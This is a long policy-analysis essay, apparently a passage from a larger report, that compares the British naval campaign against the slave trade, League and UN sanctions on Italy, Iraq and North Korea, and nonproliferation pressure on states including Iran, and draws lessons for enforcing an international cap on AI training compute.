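Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, from 1807 to 1867, is the best-known case of a strong state enforcing a rule at a loss. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. It estimates that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease.

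Enforcement through warships, diplomacy and special courts cost Britain 0.05% of national income a year, about a thirty-fifth of the total. Almost all the rest of the cost came from Britain giving up the slave trade and then slavery while its competitors carried on. British merchants lost business in Africa and the West Indies, consumers paid more for sugar, and Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850.

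Britain's naval campaign against the Atlantic slave trade had poor results for decades. Other governments agreed to ban the trade but would not let the Royal Navy search ships flying their flags, so slavers changed flags. Between 1811 and 1850 they carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic every decade. At its peak the campaign used more than 14% of the British fleet. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade only a little.

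The biggest change came in 1850, when Brazil, the largest remaining market, began to enforce its own ban on the slave trade after British warships had entered its harbours and burned slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade, and French and American decisions with the rest.

Britain also enforced selectively. Although its policy was sincere and its navy was the world's strongest, it gave way to states that could hurt it. From 1839 it searched Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and from 1845 it did the same to Brazilian ships. But when the United States objected in 1841 to British officers checking ships under the American flag, Britain backed down. In 1845 it suspended a search agreement that had angered the French, and in 1858 it withdrew its patrols from Cuban waters after a harsh American reaction.

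Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence mainly to domestic politics. The campaign's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, who did not belong to the Church of England. After 1832 they made up an estimated 21% of the electorate. Only 4 to 16% of the vote separated the two main parties in elections from 1835 to 1857, so neither could safely offend them. In 1841 the government fell after proposing to let in cheap foreign sugar grown by slaves.

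Many Dissenters also believed that God would punish England for tolerating slavery. Like the convinced government in the earlier table, they expected a disaster at home that would outweigh any loss of trade. Most politicians did not share this belief and acted because they needed the Dissenters' votes. Supporters of a compute cap might gain similar influence in a country with two evenly matched parties, if enough of them voted on that issue alone. Kaufmann and Pape warn, however, that their theory rests on a single case.

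Public support had limits too. Britain was paying to suppress the slave trade while buying sugar produced by slaves. In 1846 Parliament removed the extra duties on foreign sugar, and demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose. By the late 1840s ships were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the trade's height in the 1780s.

French and American observers suspected the patrols were a cover for British control of the seas. Kaufmann and Pape find that Britain made no noticeable material gain, though they note that it acquired Lagos in 1861. The MIRI draft's rule against using ASI as a pretext for seizing territory therefore addresses a problem that even a sincere enforcer can create.

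### A laboratory under state protection

A state that led enforcement of a compute cap would probably also lose more by obeying the cap than by policing it. The United States would have to give up training frontier models before it could credibly stop anyone else. Unlike Britain, it would be protecting its own citizens as well as foreigners, which makes the sacrifice easier to justify to people who believe in the danger. Like the slavers, developers could escape enforcement by moving their operations beyond the treaty's reach, in this case by training in a country that hadn't joined.

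The courts' methods suit a cap less well because a court punishes people for what they have already done, whereas a cap has to stop a project before it finishes. Mladić's arrest was still worthwhile after 16 years, but those enforcing a cap may have only months or days. Arrests can be fast when a government wants them, and the Philippine police took four days to arrest Duterte, but the charges concerned deaths between 2013 and 2018.

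A laboratory that a government protects is in some ways like a protected suspect. The government controls the site, the staff and the records, as Kenya's did, and other states cannot enter without its consent or without using force. But a government has a stronger reason to keep a laboratory than to keep a suspect. Serbia could surrender Mladić and lose nothing it needed for its future. A government running a forbidden training project expects the project to make it richer or safer, and might value that more than membership of a trade bloc.

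A laboratory is, however, more vulnerable to outside pressure than a fugitive. Mladić could live in a relative's house, but a large data centre is hard to hide and depends on a supply of advanced chips. Enforcing states could therefore weaken a project without entering the country, if they acted before it had all the chips it needed.

### Can selective enforcement still work?

Defenders of the ICC can reply that unequal justice still does some good. A 2016 study by Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found evidence that the court's involvement reduces the deliberate killing of civilians by governments and by rebel groups that seek legitimacy. A warrant also restricts people who are never arrested. Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa, where his attendance would have forced his hosts to choose between arresting him and defying the court. Executives and engineers at a forbidden AI project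 might mind losing their freedom to travel even more than he did.

Enforcement can also change what states regard as normal. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) argues that decades of negotiation over the slave trade produced a growing consensus that slavery was a crime against humanity. Today even governments that abuse their citizens do not defend the trade. Even if powerful states enforced a compute cap unevenly, scientists, investors and voters could still appeal to it, and some governments might then never try to break it.

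Partial enforcement can achieve less under a compute cap than it does against international crime. Each conviction brings some justice even if other criminals go free, and each capture of a slave ship freed the people on board. Under a cap, a single missed violation could undo the benefit of every successful intervention.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are ten attempts to break the cap and that each successful one has a 10% chance of producing a system nobody can control. If enforcers stop half the attempts, matching the rate at which states had carried out the ICC's warrants by mid-2024, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%. If they stop 90%, it is about 10%. If deterrence halved the number of attempts, the 40% would fall to about 23%. On these numbers, imperfect enforcement is well worth having, but even a 90% success rate, which would be excellent for a court,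 leaves a considerable danger.

But the attempts would not be equally dangerous, and the record suggests that enforcers would fail to stop the most dangerous ones. The ICC has had most trouble with suspects protected by strong states, and Britain gave way to France and the United States. Under a compute cap, the strongest states would also have the most chips. Suppose instead that nine of the ten violators are weak states, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the tenth is a great power with a 50% chance. Without enforcement, the total risk is about 54%, and stopping all nine weak states reduces it only to 50%.

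## What happens when enforcement needs the great powers to agree?

The League of Nations (1920) and the United Nations (1945) were both founded on collective security, an arrangement in which every member promises to act against whichever state breaks the peace. Members of an alliance usually know whom they expect to fight, but members of a collective security system may be called on to act against a friend or a major customer. A compute cap enforced equally against everyone would need the same commitment.

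### From the League's promise to the UN veto

Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations treated a member that went to war in breach of its obligations as having committed an act of war against all the others, and required them to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. The League's Council could only recommend what military forces each member should contribute. In 1921 the members weakened even the economic obligation by agreeing that each would judge for itself whether a breach had occurred.

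The United Nations Charter gives that judgement to the Security Council. Chapter VII sets out the procedure:

1. Under Article 39, the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
2. Under Article 41, it can order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications.
3. Under Article 42, it can use force if it considers those measures inadequate.

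Article 25 of the UN Charter requires all members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, including those they opposed. Under Article 43, members were also supposed to make armed forces available to the Council, but no state has ever signed the necessary agreement, so in practice the Council authorises willing states to use force.

An enforcement decision by the UN Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself.

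The UN's founders understood that the great powers would not join without a veto, and that forcing one of them to obey could mean another world war. During the Cold War, the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed on mandatory sanctions against only two countries, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. The Council was able to back the defence of South Korea in 1950 because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

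The effect of a veto also depends on whether a measure has an end date. Any permanent member can let a temporary measure expire by vetoing its renewal. It can also keep an open-ended measure in force by vetoing any attempt to lift it, which the lawyer David Caron called a "reverse veto". Both kinds of veto shaped the Council's later dealings with Iraq and North Korea.

### The missing oil embargo

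In October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League of Nations. Fifty governments agreed that Italy had broken the League's Covenant, and from 18 November they banned arms sales and loans to Italy, imports from it, and exports to it of certain raw materials. The export ban left out oil, steel, pig iron, copper and cotton, according to *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. It covered aluminium, which Winston Churchill later pointed out was almost the only metal Italy produced in surplus.

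Britain and France led the League, and both wanted Italy's help against Nazi Germany. Ristuccia argues in *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* that they did not realise they had to sacrifice either their friendship with Italy or the League's credibility. They lost both while trying to keep them.

Britain also feared having to fight Italy alone. The members had shared the economic sanctions but left Britain to face any retaliation. Its foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, had reports that Italy would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. In December he and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, drew up a peace plan that would have given Italy Ethiopian territory, and Hoare resigned after a public outcry. In his resignation speech, recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 19 December 1935 vol 307 cc2007-17* (1935), he said that Britain had sent a fleet and reinforcements to the region, but that no other member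 had moved "a ship", "a machine" or "a man".

Laval was doing all he could to avoid even considering an oil embargo, according to *Oil Embargo*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. The League committee responsible postponed the question indefinitely on the day Hoare spoke.

The United States, the largest oil producer, had never joined the League. According to a diplomatic report from the time, reproduced by ibiblio, League members were unlikely to cut off their own oil unless they felt that American oil would not replace it, but they would feel morally obliged to follow if the United States reduced its shipments. In February 1936 the League's experts concluded that even a universal embargo would take about three months or slightly longer to become fully effective, and that an embargo by League members alone would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy.

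Later that month the British cabinet decided to support an oil embargo. Anthony Eden, Hoare's successor, explained the decision privately to Commonwealth diplomats. *Letter from John W. Dulanty to Joseph P. Walshe* (Dulanty, 1936) reports that Britain wanted to avoid taking the lead and that Eden did not yet know what France would do. Eden proposed the embargo on 2 March, but Ristuccia reports that fierce opposition in the British and French cabinets blocked it. Germany occupied the Rhineland five days later. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital in May, and in July the League decided to end the sanctions.

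Ristuccia has estimated how an embargo on crude oil would have affected Italian industrial production. If the United States had kept selling Italy its peacetime average of about 2,000 tonnes a month, production would have fallen by about 80%. At 11,415 tonnes a month, roughly the highest monthly figure since 1929, production would have fallen by 28%, and Italy could have avoided most of that by making oil more expensive relative to labour. Washington could have called either amount normal trade. Ristuccia's model predicts that Italy would have needed no crude oil at all in June 1936, and it leaves out refined products, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The conclusion that the embargo depended on the United States is more convincing.

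The sanctions also affected states that were not their target. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, the historian Nicholas Mulder says that the threat of sanctions made Yugoslavia back down in 1921 and Greece in 1925, but he argues that in the 1930s such threats only sped up larger powers' plans for aggression. A CIA-published review of Mulder's book adds that Germany and Japan both studied how Italy had resisted the sanctions, Japan by sending a secret mission, and that both prepared alternative supplies. A state planning to break a compute cap could likewise learn from a half-enforced penalty against another state and stockpile chips.

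### Iraq from consensus to invasion

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the great powers agreed quickly. The Security Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo four days later. In November it authorised force, and by the end of February 1991 an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out.

The United States and Britain wanted to protect the Gulf's oil and stop Iraq from dominating the region. France shared those interests but spent longer looking for a diplomatic solution. The Soviet Union had armed Iraq and had a friendship treaty with it, but Mikhail Gorbachev cared more about economic help and good relations with the West. China wanted to end its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. It abstained in the vote on the use of force, and President Bush soon received its foreign minister in Washington.

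The costs were tolerable too, at least for the main enforcers. The war cost about $61 billion, and other governments, chiefly the Gulf states, Japan and Germany, paid the United States about $54 billion of that. Yemen, which voted against the use of force, lost American aid.

In April 1991 the Council adopted resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, as well as missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN commission would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would handle the nuclear ones. The ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed these steps.

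| Date | Council resolution on Iraq | For–against–abstaining | Permanent members that did not vote for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | Trade embargo (661) | 13–0–2 | None |
| November 1990 | Use of force (678) | 12–2–1 | China |
| April 1991 | Ceasefire and disarmament (687) | 12–1–2 | None |
| October 1997 | Threat of travel bans for obstructing inspectors (1134) | 10–0–5 | China, France, Russia |
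| December 1999 | New inspection body (1284) | 11–0–4 | China, France, Russia |
| November 2002 | Final opportunity to disarm (1441) | 15–0–0 | None |

The inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and helped uncover a biological weapons programme that Iraq did not admit until 1995. But the governments backing them had begun to want different things. Iraq owed Russia billions of dollars, and in 1997 the Russian company Lukoil signed a contract to develop one of Iraq's largest oil fields. French companies were negotiating for others. Russia and France also had a humanitarian case for easing the embargo, because Iraqi civilians were suffering badly under it.

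The United States increasingly wanted Saddam Hussein out of power. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the argument that sanctions should end if Iraq gave up its forbidden weapons. This gave Iraq less reason to cooperate, since disarming might not end the sanctions. Because the embargo had no end date, the United States could keep it in force no matter how many other Security Council members wanted to lift it.

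In December 1998 the inspectors reported that Iraq was still obstructing them and left the country. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, claiming authority from earlier resolutions. Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London in protest. Reports that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq made the commission even harder to defend, and inspectors did not return for nearly four years.

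The Council voted unanimously in November 2002, after the United States had threatened to invade Iraq, but its members disagreed about what the resolution allowed. The United States and Britain said they could attack if Iraq failed to comply, while France, Russia and China said the Council had to consider the matter again first. In March 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, said that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. France and Russia opposed a second resolution, so the United States and Britain dropped it and invaded on 20 March.

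American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The embargo and inspections had therefore largely achieved their purpose while the coalition behind them was breaking up. Iraq's concealment had made this success hard to see, but by 2003 the coalition's members were also divided over whether to leave Saddam Hussein in power under inspection or replace his government.

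### North Korea's new protector

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later and tightened them repeatedly until December 2017, each time unanimously.

China's votes were the most surprising, because China was North Korea's treaty ally and accounted for about 90% of its trade. China disliked the tests, partly because they gave the United States a reason to strengthen its forces nearby, and in 2017 it had to take the possibility of an American attack seriously. But it also feared that North Korea might collapse, sending refugees into China and perhaps bringing American troops to the Chinese border. Russia had less trade to lose, and it benefited from rules that kept other countries from becoming recognised nuclear powers. The United States wanted enough pressure to make North Korea disarm, and Britain and France supported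 this aim.

Oil was again difficult to agree on. In September 2017 the United States proposed cutting off North Korea's supply entirely, but China and Russia accepted only limits. That December the Council lowered the limit on refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year and declared that it would restrict oil further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile.

North Korea did so in 2022. The United States proposed the promised restrictions on 26 May, and thirteen of the fifteen members voted for them, but Russia and China vetoed them. Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier and was itself under Western sanctions, while China's rivalry with the United States had deepened. The 2017 text had committed the Council to act, but the new limits were not automatic and still needed a vote.

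In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts investigating breaches of sanctions on North Korea, and China abstained. The panel had been examining reports of North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Its mandate ended on 30 April, and North Korea signed a military alliance with Russia less than two months later. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office says in *Russia’s veto of the Panel of Experts was a calculated move* that North Korea has supplied more than 11,000 troops, along with munitions and missiles, and has received oil and other critical goods in return. In the earlier decision rule, Russia's B had become strongly negative because enforcing the sanctions would now weaken a wartime supplier.

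North Korea launched about 80 ballistic missiles between the veto and April 2026, according to the British statement. The Council met on 30 April to discuss the sanctions. A researcher presented satellite images of ships apparently loading banned cargo in North Korea, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026) reports. The United States asked for stricter enforcement and the return of the expert panel. Russia's ambassador promised more military cooperation with North Korea, and China's ambassador said the Council could revise the sanctions, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Moscow, Beijing back Pyongyang at UN sanctions meeting* (2026). The same article notes that President Trump had himself called North Korea a nuclear state and raised the possibility of sanctions relief.

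The sanctions remain legally binding because they have no end date. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reports that in September 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Andrei Rudenko, again called for revising them, objecting that they are open-ended. A group of eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, has taken over some of the panel's monitoring, but it has no UN mandate.

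Other panels have had similar trouble. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the Iran panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the United States complained that appointments to the panels for Yemen and the Central African Republic have also been delayed or refused.

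### How agreement forms and decays

Enforcement was strongest when no great power thought the violator was worth protecting and each could tolerate its share of the cost. Iraq in 1990 is the best example. Britain and France thought Italy was worth protecting, so they punished it in ways it could survive.

An alliance did not always protect a violator, however. The Soviet Union abandoned a treaty partner in 1990, and China helped to impose sanctions on its ally North Korea for eleven years. Both decided that the violator was causing them more trouble than it was worth. Great powers can also shift the other way. Russia voted to punish North Korea until 2017 but was buying its weapons a few years later, for reasons that had little to do with the nuclear programme.

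The number of states whose agreement is needed affects how long an arrangement lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each permanent member has a 5% chance each year of acquiring a reason to block a measure, independently of the others. If the measure needs annual renewal, the chance that all five still support it after n years is

0.95^(5n)

If each of five states with a veto has an independent 5% chance each year of ceasing to support enforcement, the chance that all five still support it is about 28% after five years and 8% after ten. If only two states had a veto, as on the council in the MIRI draft, the chance after ten years would be about 36%. Great powers' interests are not independent in reality, since one war can divide several of them at once, but the calculation shows why a coalition of sincere supporters may not last.

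Removing the end date keeps the law in force, but a government that no longer supports it can still stop inspecting ships or let its companies trade. The United States could preserve the embargo on Iraq by vetoing any resolution to lift it, but it could not make other governments want to enforce it.

### What sanctions research has found

In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judge that sanctions at least partly succeeded in about a third of the cases they studied since the First World War. The rate was about half when the aim was a modest change of policy, and about 30% when it was to weaken a country's military. Stopping a government from building ASI would presumably be one of the harder aims.

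Earlier studies found, oddly, that sanctions with more international cooperation did no better and sometimes did worse. This may be partly because governments seek partners for the hardest cases. Daniel Drezner found a further reason in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000). Coalition members had more trouble keeping their agreement than reaching it, and they tended to backslide unless an international organisation supported the sanctions.

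Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examined 99 cases of sanctions and found that states cooperated more when an institution called for the sanctions and when the leading state accepted substantial costs itself. The second finding is another reason for a government to halt its own large training runs before it asks others to enforce a cap. In 2009, Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan used a larger dataset that included threatened sanctions and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. Earlier findings to the contrary may have come partly from the choice of cases.

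The UN's record is less encouraging. *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), edited by Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho, assesses UN sanctions on particular people, goods or sectors against three purposes. The sanctions changed the target's behaviour in about 10% of episodes, constrained what it could do in 28%, and sent an effective signal in 27%. The rate for constraint matters most for a cap, because enforcers could succeed by keeping chips from a government that had not changed its mind, but 28% is a low rate to rely on.

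All these studies are hard to apply to a cap because of selection bias. The UN can impose sanctions only when no permanent member vetoes them, so the data leave out the violators with the strongest protectors.

### Permanent members as violators

The Security Council could still be useful against some violators. Article 39 lets the Council decide what counts as a threat to the peace. In 2004 it used Chapter VII to require every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. It could pass a similar resolution on training compute, binding even states that had refused to join the treaty. If a small country with no protector hosted a forbidden training run, the five permanent members might well agree to act.

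The great powers might also agree fast enough. The UN Security Council took four days to impose an embargo after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and five to respond to North Korea's first nuclear test. It took 56 and 82 days to respond to North Korea's two tests in 2016, while the United States and China negotiated the details. Even an 82-day response would come well before a violator with 10,000 H100s reached 10²⁶ FLOP. A violator with 100,000 would need only 29 days, so a response as slow as either of those in 2016 would come too late. The response would also have to take effect quickly, and an embargo on new chips would not.

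The most likely violators are harder to penalize. American, Chinese and French companies all train large models, so at least three permanent members of the Security Council could end up voting on cases against their own developers. Each could veto both the finding of a violation and the penalty. The General Assembly could condemn a training run that broke the cap by a two-thirds majority, but it cannot order sanctions.

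A close partner of a permanent member would have almost as much protection, and breaking the cap could earn it more. North Korea made itself valuable to Russia by supplying troops and ammunition. A state with a forbidden model could offer its protector military planning, cyberattacks or a share of the profits, which might be worth considerably more. The protector might sincerely support the cap in general and still veto action against its partner's project.

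The great powers might treat ASI differently if they came to see every project to build it as a threat to themselves. China's votes for sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017 show that a permanent member of the Security Council will make sacrifices to restrain an ally whose weapons endanger its own interests. But China still refused a complete oil cut-off because it feared North Korea's collapse more than its nuclear weapons. Under a cap, a great power protecting an ally would have to accept whatever measure would stop the training run, including cutting power to the data centre or destroying the chips.

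## What happens when states enforce arms limits on their own?

When the Security Council is divided, a government can still try to stop a weapons programme alone or with an ally. Most precedents concern nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep them and forbids them to every other party. It relies on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and contains no penalties. The United States has applied most of the pressure on violators, and Israel, which never joined the treaty, has carried out the best-known air strikes.

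### Pressure on friends

The United States has stopped several friendly governments from building nuclear weapons. South Korea started a secret programme in the early 1970s, after Washington withdrew some American troops from the country. In 1976 it gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium because the Americans had threatened the alliance. Taiwan backed down in the late 1970s and again in 1988, when one of its senior nuclear scientists defected and Washington insisted that it shut down its research reactor.

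In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that American promises of protection were not enough to stop West Germany from seeking nuclear weapons. West Germany had a treaty guarantee and hundreds of thousands of American troops, but it wanted its own bomb as well because no guarantee is certain to last. Washington had to threaten to end its military protection, while promising to continue it if West Germany complied. Such a threat works only on a client that depends heavily on its patron. In *Article Review 50*, Miller (2016) finds the argument convincing and notes that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. But he asks how much assurance is enough and why clients did not see the pressure coming.

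Economic penalties have mostly worked before a nuclear weapons programme starts. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014), which covers countries from 1950 to 2000, found that American sanctions since the late 1970s had not halted programmes already under way but had deterred other countries from starting them. Governments that depended on the United States could foresee the penalty and did not begin, so the ones that went ahead were isolated regimes with little to lose. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple did afterwards, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

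South Korea and Taiwan both stopped nuclear weapons programmes they had already started. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014) finds that a threat of sanctions can halt an existing programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of being sanctioned. Critics in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable reply that he neglects the Soviet Union's role and the tighter nuclear export controls introduced in the same years.

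A compute cap could deter American allies in a similar way, provided they expected, before starting a forbidden training run, that they would lose protection or chips because of it. The threat would be much less of a deterrent to a country that already had the chips and did not rely on the United States for its defence.

### Exceptions for Israel, Pakistan and India

Washington was more lenient with other friends. It pressed Israel about its reactor at Dimona during the 1960s, but in 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir apparently agreed that the pressure would end if Israel didn't test a weapon or announce that it had one. Rabinowitz describes similar informal deals with South Africa and Pakistan in *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*. Washington could ignore a hidden bomb, but a test would have embarrassed it. Rabinowitz and Miller argue in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (2015)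 that the United States tried to stop all three countries and settled for limits on testing and further development only when that failed.

This sort of compromise would be less useful for AI, because a cap is meant to prevent training. An ally that promised not to announce or release a forbidden model would still have trained it.

American priorities in Pakistan changed twice. The United States cut off most aid in April 1979 because Pakistan was importing equipment to enrich uranium. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main supply route for the Afghan resistance. Congress passed a law in 1981 that let aid resume. The law, in OpenJurist's *22 USC 2375*, expressly linked military aid to the Soviet presence in Afghanistan and let the president waive the nuclear penalties in the national interest.

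In July 1982 Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, told Pakistan's ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" of Pakistan's secret nuclear purchasing, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) documents an argument inside the administration over whether to enforce its own red lines. In 1987, after police arrested a Pakistani buyer, the head of the US arms control agency wanted Reagan to invoke a law that would have ended US aid to Pakistan. Reagan refused, according to the National Security Archive. The White House (1988) said that a cut-off would damage American strategic interests, destabilise South Asia and probably fail to achieve its purpose.

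Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and the next year the United States banned aid to Pakistan because of its nuclear weapons programme, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn recounts. The programme had advanced, so the change was not purely political. But B in the earlier decision rule was strongly negative while Pakistan was helping to fight the Soviet Union, and much closer to zero afterwards. Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998.

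India got the best terms. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States helped set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, and imposed sanctions when India tested again in 1998. By 2005 the United States wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China. In 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India, which could then import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. Supporters of the deal pointed out that India opened more of its civilian reactors to inspectors in return. But the deal looked like a reward for staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to countries that had renounced nuclear weapons to get the same trade.

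Marvin Miller and Lawrence Scheinman argued in *Israel, India, and Pakistan* that Washington needed to pay more attention to those three states if it wanted to restrain Iran and North Korea. A government deciding whether to join a compute cap would probably also study India's case, which suggests that other governments will eventually accept what a country has built if that country is important enough.

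### The reactors at Osirak and Al Kibar

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had reported no violation. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, argued that the reactor would make plutonium for bombs, and that an attack after it started running would spread radioactive fallout.

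Historians disagree about whether the raid helped. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material and that the attack turned a hesitant programme into a determined, secret one. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that after the raid the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and its funding from $400 million to $10 billion, though other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of his testimony. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

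Israel's raid on Syria had a clearer result. On 6 September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. American intelligence was confident that it was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria was making weapons, and President Bush had declined to bomb it himself. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that it had been building a reactor, so President Assad could avoid retaliating without losing face. He cleared the site and did not rebuild. Syria had relied on North Korean help and had no known enrichment industry, so one raid could destroy most of its nuclear program.

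### Iran from Stuxnet to the 2015 agreement

Iran was harder to stop because it made its own centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2009 and 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created together, destroyed about 1,000 of them at Natanz. Some American officials thought it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but Iran replaced the broken machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

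Diplomacy achieved more for a while. In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the EU. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and promised not to enrich above 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. American officials estimated that Iran would need a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors could check that Iran was keeping to the limits, which they cannot do after a bombing unless the country lets them in.

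In return, the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but with a way to restore them, called snapback. If a participant in the agreement complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block the sanctions' return.

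President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. European companies left Iran to keep their access to the American market. From 2019 Iran broke the limits in stages, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected that it had given up that right by leaving the agreement.

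The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) warned that the United States could no longer offer meaningful relief to countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had remained under sanctions after dismantling its weapons, and Washington had abandoned a deal that had frozen North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. A government considering giving up its AI chips would likewise want to know what a later American president could take back.

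### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of sanctions

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its inspection duties. Around the same time Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. They had to cancel because Israel started bombing Iran that day, as Murphy and Götz report in *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan* (2026).

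The United States joined in on 22 June, attacking nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump called the programme "obliterated". In a leaked early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months. The Pentagon later put the delay at about two years.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the decision failed a week later. The sanctions returned on 28 September despite the objections of Russia and China, both permanent members, so the mechanism had worked as its drafters intended. But the two countries called the sanctions invalid and refused to apply them, and China was already buying most of Iran's exported oil. Iran declared the 2015 agreement over in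 October, mainly because of the restored sanctions, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026).

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, during negotiations over its nuclear programme. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American government's stated reasons ranged from preventing an Iranian bomb to regime change and control of Iran's oil and gas.

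Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies around the Gulf. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, causing the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. By November the Pentagon estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion on the war. Several truces had failed by then, and American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site on 17 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

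Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the nuclear programme survives. Inspectors used to visit Iranian sites almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that since June 2025 they have been unable to verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. Inspectors also do not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. However, Russia and China can veto any new Security Council penalty.

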